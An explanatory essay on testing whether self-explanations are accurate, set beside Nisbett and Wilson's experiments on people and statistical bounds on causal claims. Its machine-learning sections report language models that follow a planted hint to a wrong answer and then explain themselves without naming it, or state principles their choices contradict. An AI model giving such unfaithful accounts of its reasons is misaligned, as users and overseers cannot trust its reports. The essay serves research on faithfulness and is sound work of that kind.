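# Testing whether self-explanations are accurate in humans and language models

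## What would make a self-explanation true?

A self-explanation is a statement by a person or a language model of why it gave an answer, made a choice or acted. People give self-explanations to doctors, employers, courts and each other. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, give them whenever a user asks and often without being asked. Psychologists have long doubted that people's self-explanations are reliable, and machine-learning researchers now have the same doubt about those of language models. Checking a self-explanation requires ground truth, meaning evidence about the real cause that does not depend on the explanation being tested. The amount of ground truth a tester can get differs a good deal between people and models.

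Take a shopper at a table with four pairs of nylon stockings. She picks the pair on the far right as the best, and when an interviewer asks why, she praises the knit. The four pairs are identical. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe such a table, at which shoppers strongly favoured the right-hand end and never brought up position themselves. (The remark about the knit is an illustration. The two psychologists list knit, sheerness and weave as reasons that sound right, without quoting a shopper.)

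Suppose an experimenter gives a language model a multiple-choice question and adds a sentence above it: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." Option X is wrong. The model answers X, and when asked why, it discusses the facts of the question without mentioning the expert. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) ran this test on several small models. The added sentence made the wrong answer far more common, and the models' later explanations seldom mentioned that sentence.

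Whether the shopper's explanation is true depends on what she means by "because of the knit". She is wrong if she means that the knit set this pair apart from the other three, since all four had the same knit, but she may be right if she means that she felt the stockings, liked the knit and chose with that in mind.

### Three claims in one short answer

An explanation can include claims that some input made a difference, that a certain internal process ran, and that the speaker acted on a certain reason. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

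A claim that something made a difference is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if that thing had been different. The usual check is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) give the example of a model that turns down a job candidate with a biology degree. The experimenters ask it for the smallest edit to the résumé that would change its decision, and it replaces the biology degree with one in computer science. They then submit the edited résumé in a new session and the model accepts the candidate, so the explanation passes the check. They use a new session because in the old one the model might accept the candidate only because they had just asked for a résumé it would accept.

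Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, express the test as a formula. They insert a word or phrase $\Delta$ into a prompt and compare the model's decision before, $Y$, with its decision after, $Y'$. Influence $I$ is 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if not. Mention $M$ is 1 if the model's explanation of $Y'$ cites $\Delta$ and 0 if not. The explanation passes when $M = I$. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model judges that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If inserting the word "secretly" makes the model answer that Jordan wanted to take credit, the explanation must mention the secrecy to pass. An explanation would also fail if it cited the word when the word had not changed the decision. The test does not identify what else influenced the decision, or depend on knowing it.

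A cause can pass the but-for test without making sense as a reason. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that deleting a comma can change a model's answer. The comma then passes the test, although nobody would call it the model's reason. They also note that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. Cheah and colleagues avoid this problem by switching the randomness off. A tester who leaves it on has to compare how often each answer comes up before and after the change. The test also fails when two causes were each enough to produce the answer, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

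A claim about a process is harder to refute this way. Suppose the shopper says that she felt all four pairs in turn and compared them. The effect of position does not show that she is wrong. Nisbett and Wilson were unsure why the right-hand end won, and guessed that shoppers carry over a habit of shopping around and hold off on the garments they see first. A shopper with that habit could describe her inspection correctly even if the order of the pairs determined her choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about this experiment, argues that sceptics about introspection look for the causes of a decision process, when the proper object of introspection is the process itself. The distinction is sound, but it supports only part of the shopper's explanation. If she adds that the comparison turned up a better knit, she is wrong about the stockings, even if she reports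 her impression of them accurately.

A model might similarly claim that it ruled out the other options one by one. Editing the prompt gives only weak evidence about this claim, because different processes can lead to the same answers. For example, two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result every time.

The remaining claim is that the shopper wanted good stockings, took a fine knit as a sign of quality, and chose for that reason. A reason in this sense is something the speaker treated as counting in favour of the choice, and philosophers disagree about whether it must also be a cause. Despite their scepticism, Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person may know what she was attending to or intending when an observer does not. Her conduct also provides evidence, since someone who chose stockings for their knit should care about the knit next time.

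In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) base a test for models on a similar idea, that a good explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They gave GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, a dilemma in which driving on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to drive on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle can't account for both answers. The men died both times, which hints that the victims' sex influenced the choices but doesn't establish it. One pair of answers could be a fluke, though Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, behaved similarly on the same question.

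### Faithful, plausible and correct

Machine-learning researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right to a listener, whether or not it is faithful. Later work adopted this distinction as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural-language processing), though they credited earlier papers for the definitions. They worried that a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong account of how the program reached it, may be worse off than a judge given no account.

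Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human raters should play no part in measuring faithfulness. Raters who understood how the model worked would not need the explanation, and raters who don't understand it can only judge how good the explanation sounds. Measuring whether explanations make users better at their jobs doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could tell which answers were wrong, even though none of the highlights would show what the model had relied on.

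An explanation can be faithful even if the speaker guessed it, because faithfulness depends on whether the explanation matches the cause, not on how the speaker arrived at it. A man asked why he enjoyed a party may say that he liked the people. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has only asked himself why people in general enjoy parties and checked that his worst enemies were not there, but his answer may still be true. Madsen and colleagues see the same possibility in models. A model that imitated human behaviour well enough, both in deciding and in explaining, would pass their check without any knowledge of its own workings. But a speaker who relies on a general theory will give the usual answer even when the theory does not fit, and the explanation will then be wrong.

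An explanation can also be incomplete without being false. Nisbett and Wilson ran a second test with four nightgowns that did differ from one another, and position mattered there as well. A shopper who credited the fabric could have named one real cause and missed another. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the factors they studied may have been necessary but not sufficient, and that people may have been right to think something else mattered more. The shopper's account is incomplete if it omits position, and it becomes false if she presents the fabric as the only cause or denies that position played any part. Cheah and colleagues' formula counts the omission of an influential factor as a failure, whatever else the model got right. That is reasonable when auditing a model for hidden influences, but the score does not distinguish false statements from omissions.

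Whether a self-explanation is true is separate from whether the answer is correct. Suppose the expert's sentence had named the right option and the model had followed it. The model could then give a sound argument for the correct answer that was still a false account of how it reached that answer. A model that followed the expert to a wrong answer, and said so, would be explaining its mistake faithfully. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn most about explanations that are convincing but misleading, since a reader can't detect the fault from the text.

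Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail a test of perfect faithfulness. They called instead for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

### How a model answers, and then explains

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, and then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other tokens, a feed-forward step processes the result further, and the model adds the output of both to what was already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes this as

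$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $h^{l}$ is the list for one token after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of the attention step and $f^{l}$ that of the feed-forward step. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the computation in the same terms. The numbers that the network computes while it processes an input are its activations. Its weights, by contrast, are the numbers that training has fixed and that stay the same from one prompt to the next.

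After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, the program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The program can instead take the most likely token every time, which removes the randomness.

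When a user then asks why, the same network runs on a longer text, which now contains the question, the answer and the request for an explanation. Cheah and colleagues write the two steps as separate functions:

$$Y = f(X, U_Y), \qquad Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)$$

$X$ is the prompt, $Y$ the answer and $Z$ the explanation, and the two $U$ terms stand for everything else that affects the output, such as tendencies from training and randomness in sampling. The explanation depends on the prompt and the answer, but $g$ receives no record of how $f$ produced that answer. An experimenter can even supply an answer that the model never gave. Eftekharizadeh held the answer at X throughout, so on questions where the expert's sentence had not swayed the model, it had to explain a choice it had not made.

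Researchers disagree about whether $g$ can access what happened in $f$. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, and so are unlikely to be introspecting when they explain themselves. Madsen and colleagues allow that a model could in principle consult or simulate its own earlier decision, since the same weights produce both answer and explanation. They seem to be right that this is possible, because attention lets later tokens draw on activations at earlier ones, including those at the expert's sentence. Eftekharizadeh leaves open whether a given explanation uses that route, and the transcript isn't enough to tell. If the explanation doesn't mention the expert, the computation behind it may have ignored the expert's sentence or used it without naming it, and the text could be the same in both cases.

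All this concerns explanations that come after the answer. Many models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning can be one of the causes of the answer, because the model computes its answer from text that includes it.

To look past the transcript, a tester needs white-box access, which is the ability to read and change a model's weights and activations as well as its inputs and outputs. Developers have it for their own models, and anyone with enough computing power has it for models whose weights are public. Madsen and colleagues note that with many other models, outsiders can only send prompts and receive replies. Running a question with and without the expert's sentence still gives ground truth, though only about the difference that sentence makes. Madsen and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic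 about claims of this kind when they call the ground truth inaccessible because the models are too complex for people to analyse by hand. The result of such a comparison holds only for the model tested, since a phrase that changes one model's decision may not change another's. For this reason, Cheah and colleagues had to build a separate set of test cases for each model.

Nobody can send the shopper back to the table with her memory wiped and the stockings in a new order. For a person and for a model, then, a tester has different evidence to work with:

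| What the speaker claims | Evidence obtainable for a person | Evidence obtainable for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Some input made a difference | Comparison of groups under different conditions; a statistical model of one person's many choices; a cause that the experimenter planted | The same prompt run again with one thing changed, many times over if the answers vary |
| A certain process ran | Indirect signs, such as timing, bodily responses and the intermediate steps a person can recall | With white-box access, activations that the tester can read and change; without it, only the text the model writes |
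| The speaker acted on a certain reason | Plans and intentions, replies to further questions, conduct in similar cases | Replies to further questions, answers to related prompts |

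## How have psychologists tested whether people know why they act?

Psychologists can't put the same person through exactly the same situation twice with only one feature changed, so they usually compare different people in a between-subjects experiment. They change one feature of a situation for one group, leave it unchanged for another, and measure the difference in the groups' behaviour, which gives the average effect of that feature. Then they ask the participants what influenced them and compare the answers with the measured effect. Wilson and Nisbett (1978) report four experiments of this kind in *The accuracy of verbal reports about the effects of stimuli on evaluation and behavior*, and most of the studies they ran for their 1977 article used the same design.

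In one of those studies, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs. Some pairs were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For instance, a student who had learned "ocean-moon" might be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight of these pairs made their target answers more frequent, with the average rising from 10% to 20%. The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

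When the experimenters asked directly whether the word pairs might have had an effect, about a third of the students said yes. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was insight, so they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number who had actually been influenced. They estimated the second number by subtraction. If 20 of 100 students who learned a pair give the target answer, and only 10 of 100 others do, then the pair probably influenced 10 students, though nobody can tell which 10. The ratio should be near 100% if people know what influenced them. Across the eight target words it ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the estimated number influenced.

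### Causes that people missed

*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) tested a less trivial judgment than the word-pair study did, one that people make every day. Students watched a videotaped interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both tapes, but most of those who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students in both groups denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

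Nisbett and Wilson conclude that these students had cause and effect exactly backwards, which goes a little further than the design allows. The experiment shows that the teacher's manner changed how people heard his accent, which makes the students' denial hard to believe. But everyone heard the same accent, so the experiment did not test whether the accent also made people like him less.

Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment, published in 1931, in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People soon found three solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and Maier kept asking for another. Most people couldn't find the remaining solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After several minutes Maier, who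 had been wandering about the room, casually set one of the cords in motion. People then typically thought of the pendulum within 45 seconds. When Maier asked how they had got the idea, they said that it had just dawned on them. One, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees.

After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of them credited the swinging cord. To check such answers, Maier showed some people another hint first, a weight twirled on a cord, which he had already found did not help. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and the swinging cord had not. The people who correctly credited the swinging cord may therefore have been picking the most likely cause they could remember, without having seen a more plausible hint that could mislead them.

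Bibb Latané and John Darley's experiments, collected in a 1970 book, studied how the presence of other people affects whether someone helps. A person who overhears what sounds like an epileptic seizure in the next room is less likely to help when more people can hear it too. Latané and Darley asked participants about this influence subtly, directly, tactfully and bluntly, but they kept saying that the others had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson point out that the participants may have had a motive to deny it, since people don't like to admit that something so slight could stop them from helping a person in distress.

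Embarrassment can't be the whole explanation, though. Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a dummy pill and then a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. They told some of them beforehand that the pill would cause palpitations and trembling, expecting them to blame the pill for their symptoms and tolerate stronger shocks. Those people accepted four times as much current as the others. Only 3 of the 12 whom the experimenters interviewed said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. After hearing the full theory, they typically found it interesting and thought that many people probably would reason that way, but that they themselves had not. Even if they were right to reject the theory, what they had been told about the pill still affected how much current they accepted, and they didn't mention that either.

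### What happened at the stocking table

The stockings study needed no separate groups, because the four pairs were identical and only their positions differed. Nisbett and Wilson found the result by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the share of shoppers who chose each pair, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. With 52 shoppers, that comes to about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If all four positions were equally attractive, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The 378 people who judged the nightgowns also tended to choose those on the right. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried look that suggested they thought they had misheard or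 that the interviewer was mad.

Later research hasn't found a general bias towards items on the right. Bar-Hillel (2011), in *Location, Location, Location*, surveyed choices among things displayed side by side and found no consistent pattern, though an advantage for the middle was the most common. Dayan (2011), in *Nudge to nobesity II*, counts the stockings as one of only three exceptions to that middle advantage and adds another, in which dishes on a menu sold better at the top or bottom of their list than in the centre. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, tested the rightward bias and found it in only one specific spatial arrangement. Nakajima and colleagues mention a study of athletic socks in which the rightward bias appeared only when shoppers were in a hurry.

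The clearest conflict is between studies of supermarket shoppers. In California, Nicholas Christenfeld found that when a product filled four rows of a shelf, shoppers took 71% of the items from the middle two. Nakajima and colleagues repeated the study in Japan and found that shoppers favored the right, taking 29% of items from the rightmost of four rows and 21% from the leftmost. They suspect that the hand shoppers use matters more than the place. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima had put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant so that they would pick items from a shelf with the other hand. People using the right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those using the left took 63% from the leftmost.

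Position may still have influenced choices at Nisbett and Wilson's table, despite these findings. A bias that depends on the layout could have operated there, and taking a tin of soup is a different task from judging which stockings are best made. But the best-known example of people overlooking a cause of their own choices rests on an effect that appears inconsistently, for reasons nobody has established.

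Researchers also dispute whether the interviewers asked the right question. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) set out four requirements for testing whether people are aware of an influence. The answers should not depend on a wish to please or to look sensible, and the question should be asked during the decision or very soon after it, with the same reminders present that prompted the behaviour, and concern the information that people actually used. They argue that the question about position fails the last requirement. A shopper might work from left to right, comparing each pair of stockings with the one before and preferring the newer pair whenever it is no worse. If the stockings are identical, she will choose the pair on the far right, even though she considered only quality. In their view, saying that position unconsciously influenced her is like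 saying that the day of the week unconsciously influenced a woman who viewed a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and took the last one. Smith and Miller had made the same argument in 1978.

Even if she did choose that way, her denial would be partly wrong, because a different order on the table would have led her to a different pair. The comparison rule is also a conjecture. Anyone following it strictly would take the last pair, and 60% of the shoppers did not. Nisbett and Wilson never asked people whether they had compared the pairs in turn, so the study can't show that they were unaware of it. Sher and Winkielman (2014), replying to Newell and Shanks, agree that the strength of evidence for unconscious influence depends on the quality of the questions people are asked, but think that Newell and Shanks understate how much of this evidence there is.

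### Influences that people reported and the experimenters could not find

People can also credit something that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some read the original, while others read a version missing a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. The students then rated the extract's emotional impact on a seven-point scale, and removing either passage changed the average rating by less than a tenth of a point. Yet 86% of those who had read about the crib said it had heightened the impact, and two thirds of those who had read the description of the baby thought it had made a difference. Students who had read a shortened version, and saw the missing passages only afterwards, predicted much the same effects.

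In another study, 90 students watched a documentary, some with a power saw running in the corridor and some with the projector out of focus. Neither disturbance detectably affected their ratings of the film. Among those who heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of those who saw the blurred picture said the same about the focus, which Nisbett and Wilson call the one case of reasonably good accuracy they found.

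Finding no change in an average is weaker evidence than finding a change. The Updike study had about 38 readers in each condition, too few to rule out a modest effect. The average could also have barely changed if the passage affected some readers but not others, or affected readers in opposite directions.

The way the experimenters asked their questions is also a problem. Participants pick up hints about what an experimenter expects, which psychologists call demand characteristics, and may answer accordingly. Showing a student a passage and asking how it affected her gives such a hint, as does apologising for the noise and then asking whether it lowered her ratings. Nisbett and Wilson admit that demand characteristics could have contributed to these results. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, go much further, concluding that Nisbett and Wilson's data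 as a whole do not withstand an analysis for demand characteristics and that their review of earlier research was selective.

Their objection is strong against the studies of ineffective influences but weaker against the stocking study. An interviewer who asks about position hints that it matters, yet the shoppers still said it didn't. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have wanted to avoid looking foolish. The results of the word-pair study are harder to explain by embarrassment, because students failed to mention the word pairs when asked an open question, before anyone had suggested an answer that could embarrass them.

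### Guessing at a plausible cause

Nisbett and Wilson think both kinds of mistake happen because people who are asked why they did something report whatever around them seems a plausible cause of that kind of behaviour, rather than remembering how they came to do it. Fine knitting seems a more plausible reason to like stockings than their place on a table, and noise from a power saw seems a plausible reason to dislike a film.

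People judge which causes of their behavior are plausible in several ways. They may rely on an explicit rule, as when a driver says that he stopped because the light was changing, or on a shared sense of how people behave. They may also have noticed a pattern in themselves, such as being grumpy after a bad round of golf. When none of these helps, they look for a cause that resembles the effect.

Since many of these ideas are sound, the theory predicts that people will often be right. A man who has just been punched by a stranger will correctly say that he dislikes the stranger because of the punch. Explanations should be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. They should be poor when the cause is the order in which someone saw things, a tone of voice, or something that didn't happen. They should also get worse with time, as people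 forget what was present and fill the gaps with what is usually present.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job application from a candidate for a post at a crisis centre. They varied five factors: whether the candidate was described as attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each factor had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the application, answered general questions, such as how much a person's good looks would affect how much they liked her. This is an observer comparison, which tests whether an outsider with the same public evidence explains the behaviour as well as the person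 who acted.

The table gives the results as correlations, where 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means that one tends to rise as the other falls.

| Rating | Readers' reports compared with the true effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

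Readers were accurate about what influenced their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to count. Observers did just as well, and their answers correlated at 0.98 with the true effects. Both groups were wrong about the other ratings, in similar ways. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that psychologists should treat a correct explanation as proof of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

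That standard is useful, but the experiment is weak evidence that people never meet it. Each correlation seems to be based on only five pairs of averages, one for each factor, and with so few pairs a correlation as high as 0.84 can arise by chance. Averaging also hides any reader who understood her own reactions better than the others did. And two groups can agree without having reached their answers in the same way. For the intelligence judgment, readers who could observe their own thinking would have given much the same reports as observers who were guessing.

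Adair and Spinner regard the observer comparison as confounded. Demand characteristics are one possible confound, because an outsider who reads a description of an experiment can pick up the same hints about the expected answer as a participant. Newell and Shanks also cite later studies by Wright and Rip, Gavanski and Hoffman, and Peter White that go against the claim that observers do equally well. In these studies, people predicted their own responses better than observers could. But observers can do better than Nisbett and Wilson's did. Kuehberger and colleagues found that people correctly predicted the rightward bias when they had enough help imagining the scene, so testing observers with only a brief verbal description may underestimate what they can work out.

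### Which situations the experimenters chose

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose most of the situations they studied because they expected people to be wrong about them. They looked for influences that people would overlook and for details that people would wrongly cite as causes. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often everyday explanations are wrong, just as a study of optical illusions can show how sight fails but not how often.

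They add that the plan mostly failed. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to be harmless did. Their predictions were generally no more accurate than their participants' reports. This makes the selection less damaging than it first appears, because experimenters who can't tell what will influence people can't easily pick situations that favor their theory. The failure also fits that theory, since two psychologists guessing from what seemed plausible made the same sort of mistakes as everyone else. However, the situations were still odd, and each question was about a single detail the experimenters had chosen, which is not how people usually ask each other for explanations.

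The experimenters always questioned people seconds or minutes after the event, without having warned them that they would have to explain themselves. Nisbett and Wilson accept that this can't show that accurate reports are impossible. They write that an experimenter would have to interrupt people mid-decision to show that, after telling them to watch their own thinking and coaching them in how to describe it. They consider such procedures theoretically interesting but too far from ordinary life to be worth adopting.

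## Can an average effect show that one person's explanation is wrong?

Suppose a student in the word-pair study learned "ocean-moon", named Tide when asked for a detergent, and explained that his mother uses it. The group result casts doubt on his explanation, but some students name Tide without learning any such pair, and he might have done so too. The experimenters can't tell, because they don't know what he would have answered without the pair.

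The statistician Donald Rubin's notation of potential outcomes makes the gap explicit. $Y_i(1)$ is 1 if student $i$ would name Tide after learning the pair, and 0 if he would name something else. $Y_i(0)$ records in the same way what he would answer without it. The effect of the pair on him is

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

This is 1 if the pair makes him name Tide, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it stops him from naming Tide. Each student either learns the pair or doesn't, so one of the two terms is always unknown. In a 1986 article, Paul Holland, another statistician, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

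The average effect is easier to measure, because it is the difference between two averages:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tau_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i Y_i(1) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i Y_i(0)$$

We can estimate the first average from one group of students and the second from a different group. The groups must be alike apart from the pair, and random assignment ensures this except for chance differences. Also, no student's answer may depend on what the others learned. But a student who says the pair made no difference to him is making a claim about $\tau_i$, and the experiment estimates only the average effect.

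### How many answers came from the word pair?

If 100 students answered at the study's average rates, 20 would name Tide after learning "ocean-moon", and 10 would have named it without the pair. The pair could have prompted just ten of the 20, with the other ten naming Tide anyway. It could also have put some students off, perhaps because they noticed the connection and avoided the obvious answer. If it put off all ten who would otherwise have named Tide, it must have prompted all 20 who did.

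| How a student would answer | Students, if the pair prompted as few as possible | Students, if it prompted as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tide with or without the pair | 10 | 0 |
| Tide only with the pair | 10 | 20 |
| Tide only without the pair | 0 | 10 |
| Something else either way | 80 | 70 |

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, turned this kind of reasoning into general formulas. They define the probability of necessity, $PN$, as the chance that an outcome which followed a factor would not have occurred without it. Let $p_1$ be the share of people who show the outcome with the factor and $p_0$ the share who show it without. Given random assignment,

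$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

For the word pairs, the lower limit is (0.20 − 0.10)/0.20 = 0.5 and the upper limit is 1. Sampling error aside, at least half of the students who gave the target answer after learning the pair would not have given it otherwise, and this may be true of all of them. Nobody can say which students they were. A cleverer analysis of the same two percentages can't narrow the range, because every value in it is consistent with them.

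The range shrinks to exactly 0.5 if learning the pair never stops a student from naming Tide, an assumption called monotonicity. This is hard to defend here, since which detergent comes to mind probably depends partly on luck. Suppose that every student has a 20% chance of naming Tide with the pair and a 10% chance without it, and that the two outcomes are independent. Then 90% of those who named Tide after learning the pair would have named something else without it, so $PN$ is 0.9. Students who named Tide and denied that the pair influenced them would be wrong 90% of the time in this case, compared with 50% under monotonicity.

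Courts face the same problem when someone exposed to something harmful gets an illness that unexposed people also get. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned legal responsibility if the exposure more than doubled the risk. This rule is a cautious version of the "more probable than not" standard, because more than doubling the risk puts $PN$ above 0.5 even without monotonicity, as long as exposed and unexposed people don't otherwise differ. The word pairs exactly doubled the frequency of target answers, so a case against one student's denial would narrowly fail under this rule.

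A student whose answer depended on the pair is wrong if he says that the pair made no difference, but he may still be right when he cites his mother as a cause. Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, the chance that someone who had neither the factor nor the outcome would have shown the outcome if given the factor. For the word pairs, it lies between 0.11 and 0.22. So at least 78% of the students who would not have named Tide without the pair would not have named it with the pair either. When the pair did make a difference, something else must have contributed, such as chance or having seen the box at home.

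These limits depend heavily on random assignment. With it, the share of students who would name Tide only if they had learned the pair is between 10% and 20%. If students had chosen which pairs to learn, and half had learned this one, the same percentages would place that share only between 0 and 55%. The wider range comes from a formula of Tian and Pearl's, which *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains.

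Knowing more about the students can also narrow the limits. Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, splits people by a known characteristic, works out the limits for each subgroup and combines them. Suppose that 10 of the 100 students grew up with Tide, and that nine of them would name it without the pair and all ten would with the pair. Of the other 90, one would name it without the pair and ten would with the pair. The totals are still 10 and 20, but $PN$ for the whole group now lies between 0.5 and 0.55.

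Judging one student also becomes much easier. Among those who grew up with Tide, the pair accounts for only one of the ten answers, so a student who denies the pair's influence is probably right. Among the rest, it accounts for at least nine of the ten, so the same denial is probably wrong. These numbers are invented, and few characteristics predict people's answers this well. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the limits differently, by adding what researchers know about how the causes are connected.

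### What the awareness ratio can show

Nisbett and Wilson did not try to judge individual students. Their "awareness ratio" of reported to estimated influences ranged from 0 to 244%. The ratios of zero are good evidence that some people overlooked a cause. If a word pair influenced at least ten students and none of them reported it, at least ten missed it, though we can't tell which ones. In general, the number who missed an influence is at least the estimated number influenced minus the number who reported it.

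High ratios are harder to interpret. Nisbett and Wilson's subtraction gives the number prompted minus the number put off, so it gives only a minimum for the number prompted. In the right-hand column of the table, the pair prompted 20 students, but the estimate would still be 10. If all 20 reported the influence, they would all be right and the ratio would be 200%. Even a ratio of 244% could include no false reports, provided that only students who gave the target answer reported an influence and that the answer was at least 59% as common without the pair as with it.

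The ratio is also unstable, because the estimate is a difference between two small numbers. Suppose 8 of the 40 students who learned a pair gave the target answer, and 4 of the 40 who didn't. The estimated number of students influenced is then 4. If two more students in the second group had happened to give that answer, the estimate would be 2, and the ratio would double for the same number of reports. This instability probably explains some of the spread from 0 to 244%.

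A ratio of exactly 100% would not show that the students who reported an influence were the ones influenced. In the left-hand column of the table, the pair prompted ten students to name Tide, and another ten would have named it anyway. If the first ten all denied the pair's influence and the other ten all credited it, the ratio would be 100% and all 20 students would be wrong.

Counting people in this way doesn't work when the outcome is an amount. In the shock experiment, the pill may have affected only the 3 people out of 12 who said they had blamed it for their symptoms. If those 12 were the whole group, and the other nine behaved like people who weren't given the pill story, the three would have had to accept, on average, 13 times as much current as people without the story to make the group's average four times as high. That is hard to believe, but we would need each person's figures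 to rule it out.

### When the average does not move

Suppose half the people who read a story call it moving, and so do half of those who read a version with one passage removed. The passage may have affected nobody, or it may have changed every reader's verdict, half in one direction and half in the other. An average effect of zero therefore can't show that a particular reader is wrong when she says the passage affected her.

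An average effect can still be evidence against the reports of a large number of readers who all describe an effect in the same direction. In the Updike study, neither passage changed the average rating by even a tenth of a point. Yet two thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said it made a difference, and Nisbett and Wilson add that two and a half times as many said it heightened the impact as said it reduced it. So about 48% of these readers reported a heightened impact and 19% a reduced one. If the description raised the first group's ratings by one point each and lowered the second group's by two and a half, the average would stay the same and both groups would be right.

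The passage about the crib leaves less room for this, because 86% of its readers said it had heightened the impact. If it had raised each of their ratings by a full point, the other 14% of ratings would have had to drop by more than five points each to keep the average change so small, on a scale with only six points between its ends. So, again leaving sampling error aside, the passage can't have raised the ratings of all those readers by that much. But it could have raised each of them by a tenth of a point, and a reader who meant only that the crib made the scene slightly worse may have been right.

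### Smith and Miller's reply

In a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, the psychologists Smith and Miller complained that the pair define causes in a way that prevents people from identifying them. MacCoun's (1983) thesis reviewing the dispute, *In Search of Introspection*, explains that a participant in a between-subjects experiment meets only one version of a situation and so can't tell what difference that version makes. The experimenters can't tell either until they compare the groups. Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, mockingly suggested "proving" that people lack self-insight by deceiving them, showing them one condition each, and asking them to identify what the experimenter had manipulated.

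Nisbett and Lee Ross answered in a 1980 book that ordinary life is no different. People meet a warm Belgian psychology instructor or a cold one, never two who are otherwise identical, and so, as MacCoun quotes them, "life itself has a between design". They added that someone who sees several versions might work out what influenced her by watching her own responses, without introspection. This is a good answer to the charge that the question was unfair. Whether or not it was fair to ask, a student who confidently says that the word pair had no effect on him has no comparison to support that claim. But this argument doesn't show how to tell whether that particular student is wrong.

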